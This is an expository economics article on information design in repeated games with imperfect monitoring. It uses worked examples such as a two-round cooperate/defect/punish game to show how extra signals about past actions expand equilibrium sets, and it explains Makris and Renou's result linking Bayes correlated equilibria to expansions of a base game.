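# Information Design in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring: How Extra Signals about Past Actions Change the Set of Equilibria

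## Repeated games, noisy signals and why information about past actions matters

A repeated game models a lasting relationship in which the same players face the same decision round after round and can base each choice on past experience. Economists use repeated games to study price-fixing among firms, dealings between companies and their suppliers, the credibility of governments and the upkeep of shared pastures. In many of these relationships, nobody sees exactly what the others did, a condition game theorists call imperfect monitoring. For example, a cartel member who sees the market price fall cannot tell whether a partner secretly sold more than agreed or customers bought less.

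Information design is the study of what changes when players receive more or different information while their possible actions and payoffs stay the same. In repeated games, this means studying how extra signals about past actions expand or shrink the set of equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which no player can gain by deviating alone).

Robert Aumann published the first general theorem on repeated games in 1959. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) traces the research from that theorem to the study of noisy signals, in which Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 paper on cartels was an early landmark. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris worked out the theory of information design for one-shot games in 2016, and Makris and Renou's *Information design in multistage games* (2023) extended it to games with several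 stages, including repeated games.

### The parts of a repeated game

The stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. It consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player i, and a payoff function uᵢ(a), which gives player i's payoff for every action profile a (one action for each player). In every round the players choose their actions simultaneously and then learn something about what happened.

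What the players learn depends on the monitoring structure, a rule p(y | a) that gives the probability of each combination of signals y = (y₁, …, yₙ) when the players have chosen the profile a. Player i sees only the component yᵢ. Under perfect monitoring, everyone's signal is the action profile itself. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates the noisy cases with two models of competing firms. In Green and Porter's model, firms choose how much to produce and then all observe one market price, which also depends on random demand. Monitoring is public because all the firms see the same noisy signal. In a model that George Stigler described in 1964, each firm sets a price, and monitoring is private because each then sees only its own sales, which depend on luck as well as on its rivals' prices.

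A player's history at the start of a round is the list of that player's own past actions and signals. A strategy assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every possible history. Because a strategy can depend only on the history, a player can reward or punish a rival's past conduct only as far as the signals reveal it. Sorin (1992) makes the same point when defining the subject in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, saying that players may take into account what they know about what happened earlier.

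When the game has no fixed end, players weigh the future with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one round away counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away δ² times, and so on. Player i's payoff for the whole game is

(1 − δ) × [uᵢ(a₁) + δuᵢ(a₂) + δ²uᵢ(a₃) + …].

The factor 1 − δ at the front only sets the scale, so that a player who earns 3 in every round has a total of 3. This makes the repeated game easy to compare with the stage game. In a game of two or three rounds, theorists often leave out discounting and add up the payoffs.

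A player's continuation payoff is what the player expects to earn from the next round onwards. Let wᵢ(y) be player i's continuation payoff after the public signal y. Suppose the players are supposed to choose the profile a, but player i could earn g more today by switching to another action. Today's payoff has weight 1 − δ, so this gain counts for (1 − δ)g. The switch also changes the probabilities of the signals, and therefore the expected value of wᵢ(y). Player i stays with a if δ times the expected fall in wᵢ is at least (1 − δ)g. If the signals have the same probabilities whatever i does, the expected fall is zero and player i gains by switching.

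A natural lower bound on a player's continuation payoff is the minmax payoff. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, defines it as the lowest payoff to which a player's opponents can hold that player if the player anticipates their actions. Formally, player i's opponents choose their (possibly random) actions to minimise the maximum of uᵢ over i's own actions. A player who responds as well as possible in every round earns at least this much, so no equilibrium can give less. With three or more players, however, opponents who can secretly coordinate their random choices may be able to push the payoff lower, and the lower bound is then the correlated minmax payoff.

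In an infinitely repeated game with perfect monitoring, where players care about long-run average payoffs, every feasible payoff combination that gives each player at least their minmax payoff is an equilibrium payoff. This is Aumann's 1959 theorem in the simple case where only single players deviate. Game theorists suspected the result before anyone proved it, which is why it is called the "folk theorem". Much of the later literature is about how far it holds when players are impatient or monitoring is noisy.

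### What counts as an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is optimal against the others. The definition assumes that players know the game they are in. John Harsanyi extended it to games of incomplete information, where players may be unsure of one another's preferences or other facts that affect payoffs. Each player's private information is called their type, and a strategy gives an action for every type. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, every action that a player of a given type takes with positive probability maximises that player's expected payoff, given what their type implies about the facts and the other players.

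Correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, lets players' choices depend on related observations. The easiest way to picture it is with a mediator who draws an action profile from a known probability distribution σ and privately recommends to each player that player's part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. For every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′, the condition is

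Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions and both sums run over all of them. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are statistically independent.

In the Academy's example, two countries dispute territory, and each can mobilise or refrain. If both mobilise, war is likely, which is the worst outcome for both. A mediator sometimes tells one country, chosen at random, to refrain, and at other times tells both. A country that hears nothing knows its rival has been told to refrain and will do so, so it mobilises. A country told to refrain doesn't know whether its rival was told the same, and with suitable probabilities it obeys. The two countries therefore never mobilise together. The mediator changes only their information, not their available actions or the payoff from each outcome.

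In a repeated game, threats to punish must also be credible, because a threat deters nobody if the punisher would rather not carry it out. Under perfect monitoring, theorists therefore usually look for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that would never arise if players followed them. With noisy signals, they use similar equilibrium concepts.

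### The analyst's question and the designer's

Makris and Renou set out two problems that lead to the same mathematics. In the first, an analyst knows the rules of a game but not what its players know. Their example is the weekly auctions in which central banks lend to commercial banks. Regulations describe the auction format in detail, but it is much harder to model the information that the banks receive over time and their communication with the central bank. The analyst can write down a base game containing only the signals that the players certainly have, and then ask which outcomes could arise under some set of additional signals, with the rest of the game unchanged.

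Econometricians face this problem when they apply a game-theoretic model to data. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) assumes that players follow a Bayes–Nash equilibrium under an information structure the researcher does not know. Because computing that equilibrium's predictions requires knowing the structure, the paper uses Bayes correlated equilibrium, which extends Aumann's correlated equilibrium by letting the imaginary mediator also use facts that the players do not know. Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, study a narrower version of the problem, in which an analyst knows each player's beliefs approximately but not how those beliefs are correlated, and wants predictions that stay nearly right in every game close to the model.

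In the second problem, a designer chooses what the players learn. The designer in Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design* (2019) commits in advance to a rule for sending messages, but cannot force an action or change a payoff. In a one-shot game, the messages concern facts about the world, such as whether an investment is sound. In a game with several rounds, the designer can also disclose what the players did earlier. Makris and Renou mention voting, where a designer can decide how much to reveal about votes already cast. In *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (2025), the designer releases information step by step to agents who also act step by step, and the links between periods make the problem hard.

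Bergemann and Morris call the designer's version literal and the analyst's metaphorical. For example, an analyst who wants to find the highest price that a cartel could sustain under any information can imagine a designer who chooses the information to maximise the price. Both problems begin by finding every outcome that some information could support. The designer then picks a favourite from this set, assuming that players will play the designer's preferred equilibrium if the chosen information allows several. This assumption does not limit the analyst, who wants the whole set anyway.

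### A game of two rounds

A small example shows why signals about past actions matter. Row and Column play the following stage game twice, and each player's total payoff is the undiscounted sum of their payoffs in the two rounds. The letters stand for cooperate, defect and punish, and each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| Row's action | Column plays C | Column plays D | Column plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
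| C | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| D | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| P | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The game is a variant of an example by the economist Robert Gibbons. *Repeated Games*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes, works through that example with perfect monitoring. We assume that the players receive their payoffs only after both rounds are over. Otherwise Row, having played C, could infer Column's action from whether the payoff was 4 or 0. Wolitzky avoids this problem instead by treating the numbers in the matrix as averages and letting each player's actual payoff depend only on that player's own action and the signal.

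The second round is the last, so players consider only that round's payoffs. D gives a higher payoff than C whatever the opponent does, so nobody plays C. P does as well as D only if the opponent is certain to play P. The stage game therefore has exactly two Nash equilibria: DD, where each player gets 3, and PP, where each gets 1. (DD means that both players choose D, and likewise for the other pairs.) If both players observe a lottery that selects between these equilibria, any expected payoff from 1 to 3 is possible. Private recommendations add nothing, because a player told to play P must be sure that the opponent was told the same. The minmax payoff is also 1, because an opponent who plays P limits a player to 1, and a player who chooses D always gets at least 1.

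Suppose the players want to choose CC, the pair with the highest joint payoff, in the first round. A player who switches from C to D gains 1, getting 5 instead of 4. The best way to support CC is to play DD in the second round after good news and PP after bad news, so that bad news lowers each player's payoff from 3 to 1, the largest loss possible in that round. If the switch to D lowers the probability of good news by Δ, the expected loss is 2Δ, which offsets the gain only when Δ is at least 1/2. A player never benefits from switching to P in the first round, because the switch lowers the first-round payoff by 4 and can raise the second-round payoff by at most 2.

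With no signal, Δ is zero and Column's second-round play cannot depend on what Row did, so Row takes the extra 1 and CC cannot be sustained. The best the players can do is DD twice, for 6 each.

Under perfect monitoring, Δ = 1. The players choose CC, then DD if both kept to the plan or PP if either did not. Each earns 4 + 3 = 7 by following the plan. A deviator would earn 5 + 1 = 6, the same sum that MIT's chapter gives for Gibbons's version.

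Next, let both players see one public signal that is "good" with probability 0.85 after CC and 0.4 if one of them switched to D. The signal is quite informative, since a bad signal is four times as likely after a deviation as after cooperation. But Δ is 0.45, so the expected loss from deviating is 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, which is less than the gain of 1. Cooperation therefore fails again, even with the harshest punishment available.

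Finally, we add a second public signal of the same quality that is independent of the first, given the actions. Multiplying the probabilities gives the following.

| Signals | Probability after CC | Probability after one switch to D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 0.7225 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| One good, one bad | 0.255 | 0.48 | 1.88 |
| Both bad | 0.0225 | 0.36 | 16 |

The last column measures how strongly each result points to a deviation. On the equilibrium path, punishment only lowers the payoffs of players who have cooperated, so they should punish first where the ratio is highest. If they punish only after two bad signals, they rarely punish cooperation, but they deter too little: a deviation raises the probability of punishment by 0.36 − 0.0225 = 0.3375, and the threshold is 0.5. Always punishing after mixed signals as well would add 0.48 − 0.255 = 0.225, which is more than the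 missing 0.1625, so it is enough to punish after them with probability 0.1625 / 0.225 ≈ 0.72. The players therefore always play PP after two bad signals, play PP with probability about 0.72 after mixed signals, and play DD otherwise.

Under this plan, cooperating players end up in PP with probability 0.0225 + 0.72 × 0.255, or about 0.207, and each loses 2 when that happens. Each therefore expects 7 − 0.41, or about 6.59, which is less than the 7 available with perfect monitoring but more than the 6 available with no signal. The random element requires a coin toss that both players can see, because a player who chose P while the other chose D would get nothing. Without such a coin, they could punish after every mixed result, which also deters deviation, by slightly more than necessary, and leaves each player with about 6.45.

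### Why news of the past changes the present

The players' actions in the first round don't change the payoff matrix in the second. Its two equilibria, DD and PP, also stay the same, so signals about first-round actions reveal nothing about the remaining payoffs. These signals still determine whether CC can occur in the first round, because the players can use them to choose between DD and PP in the second, and each player knows in the first round that they will. Wolitzky states in his lectures the general principle that the rounds of a repeated game have no intrinsic link, but play can still respond to information about past actions.

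Makris and Renou give an even simpler example. Player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 then chooses L or R. If player 2 learns nothing about the first move, the only equilibrium is B followed by R, which gives each player a payoff of 1. If player 2 sees the first move, T followed by L becomes an equilibrium, with a payoff of 2 for each. This game has no uncertainty about payoffs either, so the designer improves the result for both players just by revealing an action.

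The two-round game is also a fair miniature of longer ones. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, uses a similar device, a prisoner's dilemma followed by a coordination game, and treats the second period as shorthand for everything that would follow in an endless relationship. What the miniature distorts is the size of the stakes. In the infinitely repeated partnership game of Wolitzky's other lectures, two partners who both exert effort get 2 each, a partner who shirks alone gets 3, and if both shirk they get 0. The gain from cheating is again 1. Let a public signal be good with probability p when both work and q when one shirks. In the best equilibrium in which the partners always act alike, each earns

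2 − (1 − p)/(p − q),

provided that δ(3p − 2q) is at least 1. Put in 0.85 and 0.4, the probabilities that were too weak for the C, D, P game. The condition becomes δ ≥ 0.57 or so, and the payoff is about 1.67. The same signal is good enough here because patient partners have more to lose than the 2 points of a single final round. Greater patience does not remove the remaining shortfall of 0.33, however. It comes from false alarms, and only a better signal reduces it.

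Information about past actions can't sustain cooperation when future play can't reward or punish it. MIT's chapter shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If the number of rounds is fixed, the players defect in the last round whatever has happened. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, even though everyone sees every action. This argument doesn't apply when the stage game has several equilibria. Sorin reports a theorem of Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna for perfect monitoring: if each player has some stage-game equilibrium that gives them more than their minmax payoff, then a long enough finite repetition has Nash equilibria with payoffs close to every combination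 that the folk theorem allows. The C, D, P game meets this condition because DD gives each player 3 and the minmax payoff is 1.

The players might not carry out the punishment. After bad news, both would prefer DD to PP, so they could agree to skip it. If they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters deviation and CC cannot be sustained. Nannicini (2017), in *Formal Political Theory I*, raises this objection to Gibbons's example and then presents a solution, also from Gibbons. The solution adds two equilibria to the stage game, one with payoffs of 4 for Row and ½ for Column, the other with these payoffs reversed. The players can then punish whichever of them deviated by moving to the equilibrium that player dislikes, and the other player gains from the move and so has no wish to renegotiate. This solution would not work in the C, D, P game, because it needs signals that identify who deviated,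 and the public signal "bad" is equally likely whichever player switched to D.

For a large class of equilibria, more information can only help cooperation. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that the set of payoffs attainable in pure-strategy sequential equilibria, where players do not deliberately randomise, expands as the signal becomes more informative. The restriction to this class matters. Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi, in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, constructed finitely repeated games in which players condition on their own past actions as well as on the public signal. In these games, a less informative signal can create equilibrium outcomes that are better for the players, and play in the final round need not be an equilibrium of the stage game. In the C, D, P game,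 however, final-round play must be a stage-game equilibrium, because a player chooses P in the last round only when certain that the opponent will too.

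## Specifying the game and the signals that may be added

Whether extra information helps or harms cooperation depends on what the players already know and what counts as extra. Makris and Renou specify what the players already know in a base game. They then define what counts as extra through an expansion, a game that differs from the base game only in its additional signals.

### The base game

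The base game has a finite number of stages, T. At the start of each stage t, chance draws a state ωₜ that affects payoffs, such as the strength of demand. Each player i then receives a base signal sᵢ,ₜ, which may be private or public and may depend on past actions, past signals, and past and current states. Finally, the players choose their actions aᵢ,ₜ.

At the start of stage t + 1, player i's new information is hᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = (aᵢ,ₜ, sᵢ,ₜ₊₁), the player's own last action and latest signal. The rules of the game are a list of probabilities

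pₜ₊₁(hₜ₊₁, ωₜ₊₁ | aₜ, hᵗ, ωᵗ),

where hₜ₊₁ collects the new information of all the players, aₜ is the action profile they have just played, and a superscript t marks the full record up to stage t. The formula gives probability zero to any hₜ₊₁ that misstates a player's own action. This is how the model builds in perfect recall, the assumption that players never forget what they did or saw. Payoffs depend on actions and states but not on signals. If a signal does affect a payoff, as when a firm's sales figure is also its income, the analyst can count the signal as part of the state.

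A repeated game with imperfect monitoring is a simple case. The state never changes, so we can leave it out. The signals at stage t + 1 depend only on the actions at stage t, through the monitoring structure p(y | aₜ), and each player's payoff is the sum of their stage-game payoffs. In the C, D, P game, T is 2, the players learn nothing before the first round, and s₂ is the public signal, which is good with probability 0.85 after CC and 0.4 after one player switches to D. Because T is finite, the model doesn't cover infinitely repeated games. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017) set up the infinite version in *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, with new signals drawn after every round.

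### Adding signals

In an expansion, each player i also receives an additional signal mᵢ,ₜ before acting at stage t. Its probability comes from a kernel, a rule that assigns a probability distribution to every possible past:

ξₜ(mₜ | hᵗ, mᵗ⁻¹, ωᵗ).

The additional signals can depend on past actions, on states and base signals up to the present, and on earlier additional signals. The probability of each step in the expanded game is the original game's probability pₜ₊₁ multiplied by the kernel ξₜ₊₁, so πₜ₊₁ = ξₜ₊₁ × pₜ₊₁. Chance draws the next state and base signals exactly as before, then draws the additional signals given the result.

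One expansion gives every player the complete list of action profiles up to stage t − 1 as mᵢ,ₜ, which turns any repeated game with imperfect monitoring into one with perfect monitoring. The second public signal we added to the C, D, P game is another expansion. So is a public coin toss, since a kernel need not depend on the past. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Bounding payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, likewise treat public randomisation as part of the monitoring structure.

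Additional signals can also depend on the base signals. Suppose that in the C, D, P game an auditor investigates whenever the public signal is bad and tells both players whether anyone deviated from CC. The players choose PP in the second round only if the auditor confirms a deviation. A player who switches to D then triggers punishment with probability 0.6, for an expected loss of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the gain of 1. Players who cooperate are never punished, because the auditor clears them after a false alarm. Each earns 7, as much as under perfect monitoring, even though 40% of deviations would go undetected.

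### A signal may inform but not cause

Makris and Renou call an information structure consistent if, for every sequence of actions, summing its probabilities over all the additional signals gives the base game's probabilities for states and base signals. Every expansion is consistent. In a one-shot game, every consistent information structure is also an expansion, but this fails with several stages, so consistency cannot replace the definition of an expansion.

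Their counterexample has a single player, who chooses action 0 or 1 at the first stage. At the second stage, the state is 1 with probability 5/6 after action 1 and 1/2 after action 0. The player earns 1 if the state is 0 and nothing if it is 1. Now suppose the player first receives message 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and the chance of earning 1 is as follows.

| | After action 0 | After action 1 |
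|---|---|---|
| Base game | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| With message 0 | 1 | 0 |
| With message 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The two lower rows average to the top row, so the structure is consistent. The player's best plan is to match the action to the message, which earns 1 after message 0 and 1/3 after message 1, or 2/3 on average. No expansion can produce that result, because in an expansion action 0 leads to the good state half the time whatever message came before it, and action 1 does worse, so the player can't earn more than 1/2. The message in the table, together with the action, determines what happens next rather than reporting on something that has already happened.

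The analyst can sometimes repair such a case by rewriting the base game. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, an earlier version of their paper, use two states that behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, one at each stage. A first-stage message determines whether the second toss will match the first, so it causes the second state. If chance instead tosses both coins at the start, the same message only reveals whether they match, which makes it a legitimate additional signal. Makris and Renou note that this rewriting does not always work. In the single-player example, chance can't draw the second state at the start because its probability depends on the player's action. The analyst could have chance draw a pair of states in advance, one for each possible action, but would then have to assume how the two are correlated, which the original base game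 does not specify.

The same choice arises in repeated games, because the noise in a base signal usually has a source that somebody might forecast. Suppose the noise in the public signal of the C, D, P game comes from demand. With probability 0.4 demand is strong, and the signal is good even if one player switches from C to D. With probability 0.15 demand is weak, and the signal is bad even after CC. With probability 0.45 demand is in the middle range, and the signal is good after CC and bad after one switch. The signal is therefore good with probability 0.85 after CC and 0.4 after one switch, as before. If both players learn the state of demand before the first round, they can cooperate when it is in the middle range, because a deviation is then certain to be punished. Otherwise they play DD twice. Each player's expected payoff is 0.45 × 7 + 0.55 × 6 = 6.45, whereas the same signal without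 the forecast supports only 6.

If the base game contains only the probabilities 0.85 and 0.4, this forecast is not an expansion, because it would help predict a later base signal. An analyst who thinks firms might obtain demand forecasts should therefore model demand as a state. The analyst must then decide how demand and deviations combine, since more than one way of combining them fits the same two probabilities.

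### Signals the players already have

If the analyst leaves out a base signal that the players have, the set of predictions is too large but still contains what actually happens, because the missing signal is one of the possible additions. The set may exclude what actually happens if the analyst includes a signal that the players don't have, because an expansion can't take a base signal away.

Makris and Renou's two-move game, from the previous section, illustrates the danger. Its payoffs are as follows, with player 1, who moves first, choosing the row:

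| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 sees nothing, the outcome is B followed by R. An analyst who wrongly assumed that player 2 sees the first move would predict T followed by L, since player 2 would answer T with L and B with R. The true outcome would fit that model only if player 2 threatened to answer T with R, which is against player 2's own interest. It is therefore safer for an analyst to start with too few base signals than too many. For a designer, starting with too few is the risk, because the plan may depend on keeping players ignorant of something they already know.

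Realised payoffs are a base signal that is easy to overlook. In an example by Sugaya and Wolitzky, player 2's action L yields 2 on average if player 1 has chosen U, and 0 if player 1 has chosen D. Player 2 is supposed to see only a noisy signal, which is always m after U and is m or r with equal probability after D. If player 2 received exactly 2 or 0, player 2 could infer player 1's action from the payoff. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore make the realised payoff depend on the signal, so that it is 2 after m and −2 after r. The average is still 2 after U and 0 after D, and player 2 learns nothing from the payoff beyond the signal.

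Wolitzky's lectures use the same device, which requires realised payoffs rᵢ(aᵢ, yᵢ) that satisfy

uᵢ(a) = Σ p(yᵢ | a) rᵢ(aᵢ, yᵢ), summed over player i's signals.

In the C, D, P game, a player who chooses C should average 4 if the partner also chose C and 0 if the partner chose D. With the signal probabilities 0.85 and 0.4, this requires a payment of about 5.33 after a good signal and −3.56 after a bad one. A more accurate signal requires less extreme payments, so replacing one monitoring structure with another means recalculating them. When the signal is unrelated to the partner's action, no payments work because the average can't be both 4 and 0, so our no-signal version had to delay all payoffs until the end. An expansion requires no recalculation because the base signals and their payments stay in place.

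### The order of moves

The base game also fixes who moves when, and no additional signal can tell a player about a move that comes later or at the same time. Makris and Renou show why this matters by reversing the order in the two-move game. If player 2 moves first, player 1 can no longer influence player 2's choice. B then gives player 1 more than T against both L and R, so player 1 chooses B and player 2, expecting this, chooses R. Each gets 1 whatever signals the designer adds. With the original order, revealing the first move can give each of them 2. The two games have the same payoff matrix, and without additional signals the second mover knows equally little about the first move in both.

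In a standard repeated game, the players move simultaneously within each round, so an expansion can reveal Row's last action to Column but never Row's current one. This assumption can fail. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2025) studies markets in which supposedly simultaneous moves leak to faster participants, as when traders on a blockchain see pending transactions and act on them first. One example is a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose one bidder values the object at 10 and bids 6. A rival who values it at 7 and sees that bid can offer slightly more and win, so the object goes to the person who values it less. A suitably designed descending-price auction is strategically equivalent when there is no leakage, but only one bidder acts at each stage, so there is no simultaneous move to leak.

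If the analyst knows which player is faster, they can split each round into two stages, with a second mover who sees nothing in the base game. Expansions then cover everything from secrecy to full disclosure of the first move. For cases where the order is unknown, Doval and Ely (2020), in *Sequential Information Design*, assume that the analyst knows only the data relevant to payoffs, and characterise every outcome that could arise under some order of moves and some information. They call their solution concept coordinated equilibrium.

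Leaving the order of moves open can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Doval and Ely (2020), in *Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"*, consider one in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player loses 10. Both players defect under every expansion if they move simultaneously, and the second mover always defects if the order is known. Now let a fair coin decide who goes first, without either player learning the result, and tell each player to defect if the other has already defected and to cooperate otherwise. A player who defects after being told to cooperate is equally likely to have moved first, which leads the other to defect and loses the player 5, or second, which gains 5. These cancel out, so both players are willing to cooperate. If player 1 moves first with probability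 p, player 1 is willing to cooperate when 5p ≥ 5(1 − p) and player 2 when 5(1 − p) ≥ 5p, so both are willing only at p = 1/2.

Doval and Ely allow only games in which players can't delegate their actions to others, know which action they are taking, and can't commit in advance to part of a choice. For each condition, the supplement gives an example in which dropping that condition alone would allow additional outcomes.

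Makris and Renou's approach fits when institutions fix the rules, as in central-bank auctions, where considering a different auction format would make no sense. They concede that it was hard to identify a base game for the Brexit negotiations between the United Kingdom and the European Union, which favours the more open approach. Another advantage of their own framework is that players' actions can influence later states and signals, as when firms build up inventories. Modelling a repeated game with noisy monitoring requires this feature, because today's actions determine the probabilities of tomorrow's base signals.

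### One round's actions or the whole history

Most work on repeated games assumes stationary monitoring, in which the signals after each round depend only on that round's actions. Kernels also allow signals that depend on the whole history. Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that such signals are often realistic, since colluding firms see their own sales in every period but also hear about rivals' earlier conduct from trade associations, auditors and tax data. They cite a European Commission decision in which a typical cartel member reported its citric acid sales to a trade association every month, and Swiss accountants audited the figures every year. Stationary monitoring can accommodate the monthly reports but not a December audit that first reveals what a firm sold in January, because January's actions can't affect December's signals.

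An analyst who allows only stationary signals may therefore rule out outcomes that a real cartel could sustain with its auditors' help. Allowing a wider class of signals risks giving the players reports that no institution could supply. The choice can also affect theoretical results. Sugaya and Wolitzky's upper bound on payoffs in two-player games is exact if signals may depend on the whole history and the players are patient enough, but they conjecture that in some games the bound is too high when monitoring is stationary and the players can't talk to each other.

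## Finding every outcome that some added signals can support

A game has infinitely many expansions, because the additional signals can take any number of values and their probabilities can depend on the past in any way. An analyst therefore can't check every expansion individually. Makris and Renou instead replace the signals with private recommendations from an imagined mediator, who knows everything that has happened and suggests an action to each player at every stage. When players are free to disobey, the outcomes this mediator can bring about are exactly those that some additional signals could support.

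### Bayes correlated equilibrium

At stage t, the omniscient mediator knows the past actions and base signals (hᵗ), the states (ωᵗ) and its own earlier recommendations (âᵗ⁻¹). It draws a profile of recommended actions âₜ with probability

μₜ(âₜ | hᵗ, ωᵗ, âᵗ⁻¹)

and tells each player only that player's part. The players know the rule μ, but each sees only their own history and recommendations.

A Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) is a rule μ that makes obedience optimal for every player, provided that the others obey. Formally, for every player i and every alternative strategy τᵢ,

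Σ uᵢ(a, ω) P(a, ω | all obey) ≥ Σ uᵢ(a, ω) P(a, ω | i follows τᵢ, others obey),

where both sums run over all complete sequences of action profiles a and states ω. The strategy τᵢ can be any plan for using the player's information. For example, a player might obey for three stages and then ignore every recommendation to cooperate. If the game has one stage and no states, the condition is the same as Aumann's for a correlated equilibrium.

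In the C, D, P game, the mediator could recommend C to both players in the first round. In the second, it could recommend P to both if either disobeyed, and D to both otherwise. The players then face the same rewards and punishments as under perfect monitoring, so this rule is a BCE. Because the mediator sees the players' actions, it can punish a deviation that the other player did not see. In a communication equilibrium, which *Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) defined for games with several stages, the mediator knows only what the players report.

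### Why recommendations can stand in for all signals

By an outcome, Makris and Renou mean a probability distribution over complete records of states, base signals and actions. Their main theorem is

BCE(Γ) = ⋃ BNE(Γ_π), with the union taken over every expansion Γ_π of the base game Γ.

The left side is the set of outcomes of all Bayes correlated equilibria of the base game. The right side is the set of outcomes of all Bayes–Nash equilibria of all its expansions. The proof shows that each set contains the other.

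A BCE becomes an expansion when each player's additional signal is the name of one of that player's actions and the kernel ξₜ is the mediator's rule μₜ. This kernel is legitimate because a kernel may depend on everything the mediator knows. The players have the same information and choices as they had with the mediator. Obedience was optimal there, so playing the action named by the signal is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium here.

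For the other direction, take any expansion, with kernels ξₜ, and any Bayes–Nash equilibrium σ of it. The argument turns this equilibrium into a set of recommendations:

1. Add a dummy player who sees every state, base signal and action and reports them to a mediator. The dummy player takes no action in the game and has no reason to lie.
2. Let the mediator draw the additional signals from ξₜ, using these reports, and send each player their own signal. The players face the same situation as in the expansion, so σ is still an equilibrium.
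3. Apply the revelation principle, which Myerson and Françoise Forges proved for multistage games in 1986. It allows the mediator to keep the signals secret, work out which action each player would have chosen under σ, and recommend only that action.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Makris and Renou give a direct argument for why players obey in step 3. A player who receives only a recommendation knows less than one who receives the signal behind it, and so has fewer ways to deviate. If disobeying were profitable, there would also be a profitable deviation in the expansion, which is impossible because σ is an equilibrium there. The dummy player's honest reports make the mediator omniscient, so the result is a BCE of the base game.

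We can apply these steps to the C, D, P game with two public signals. The mediator sees the first signal and draws the second itself, without showing it to the players. It then recommends the second-round actions that the earlier plan prescribed for the two signals. The players choose the same actions with the same probabilities as before and earn the same on average.

Step 2 depends on the definition of an expansion, which requires the signals' probabilities to depend only on past events. The mediator can therefore draw the signals. In the previous section's single-player example, the message and the player's action together determined a later state. The mediator can't reproduce that message, because knowing the past doesn't let it control the later state.

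The set of BCE outcomes is also convex, meaning it contains every average of its members. If two sets of signals support different outcomes, a public lottery can decide which set the players receive, and the players then play the equilibrium for that set.

### The two-move game in full

The theorem gives a complete answer for the two-move game of the earlier sections, in which player 2 chooses L or R without seeing whether player 1 chose T or B. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are (2, 2) for TL, (0, 1) for TR, (3, 0) for BL, and (1, 1) for BR. Let μ(TL) be the probability that the game ends in TL, and likewise for the other outcomes.

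Suppose the mediator recommends L to player 2. Obeying pays 2 if player 1 chose T and nothing if player 1 chose B, while R pays 1 in either case. Player 2 therefore obeys only if T is at least as likely as B, given the recommendation. After a recommendation of R, B must be at least as likely as T. These conditions are

μ(TL) ≥ μ(BL) and μ(BR) ≥ μ(TR).

If the mediator recommends T to player 1, obeying pays 2 when player 2 goes on to play L and nothing when player 2 plays R. The average is 2μ(TL) / [μ(TL) + μ(TR)]. If player 1 chooses B instead, the mediator sees this and recommends R, so player 1 gets 1. Obedience is therefore optimal if

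μ(TL) ≥ μ(TR).

A recommendation of B needs no condition, because B gives player 1 a payoff of at least 1. If player 1 switched to T, the mediator could recommend R, which would give player 1 a payoff of 0.

Makris and Renou show that these three inequalities describe all the BCE outcomes. They also give the general rule for games in which one player moves first, another moves second, and there are no states or base signals. Every action that the mediator recommends to player 1 must pay, on average, at least

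max over a₁ of min over a₂ of u₁(a₁, a₂),

which is what player 1 can guarantee against an opponent who sees the move and responds as harshly as possible. Every recommendation to player 2 must be a best reply to what player 2 then believes about the first move.

In this game, every pair of payoffs that some signals can support is an average of the following four.

| Outcome | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
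|---|---|---|
| BR for certain | 1 | 1 |
| TL for certain | 2 | 2 |
| TL or BL, each with probability 1/2 | 5/2 | 1 |
| TL, TR or BR, each with probability 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

The payoff set has four corners. The 2021 version of the paper describes it as a triangle, whose corners would be the payoffs in the first three rows, but the fourth row also satisfies all three inequalities and its payoffs lie outside that triangle.

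The best outcome for player 1 has payoffs (5/2, 1). It can be produced with a fair coin toss that only player 1 sees. Player 1 plays T after heads and B after tails. Player 2 then receives the signal l if player 1 followed this rule and r if not, and plays L after l and R after r.

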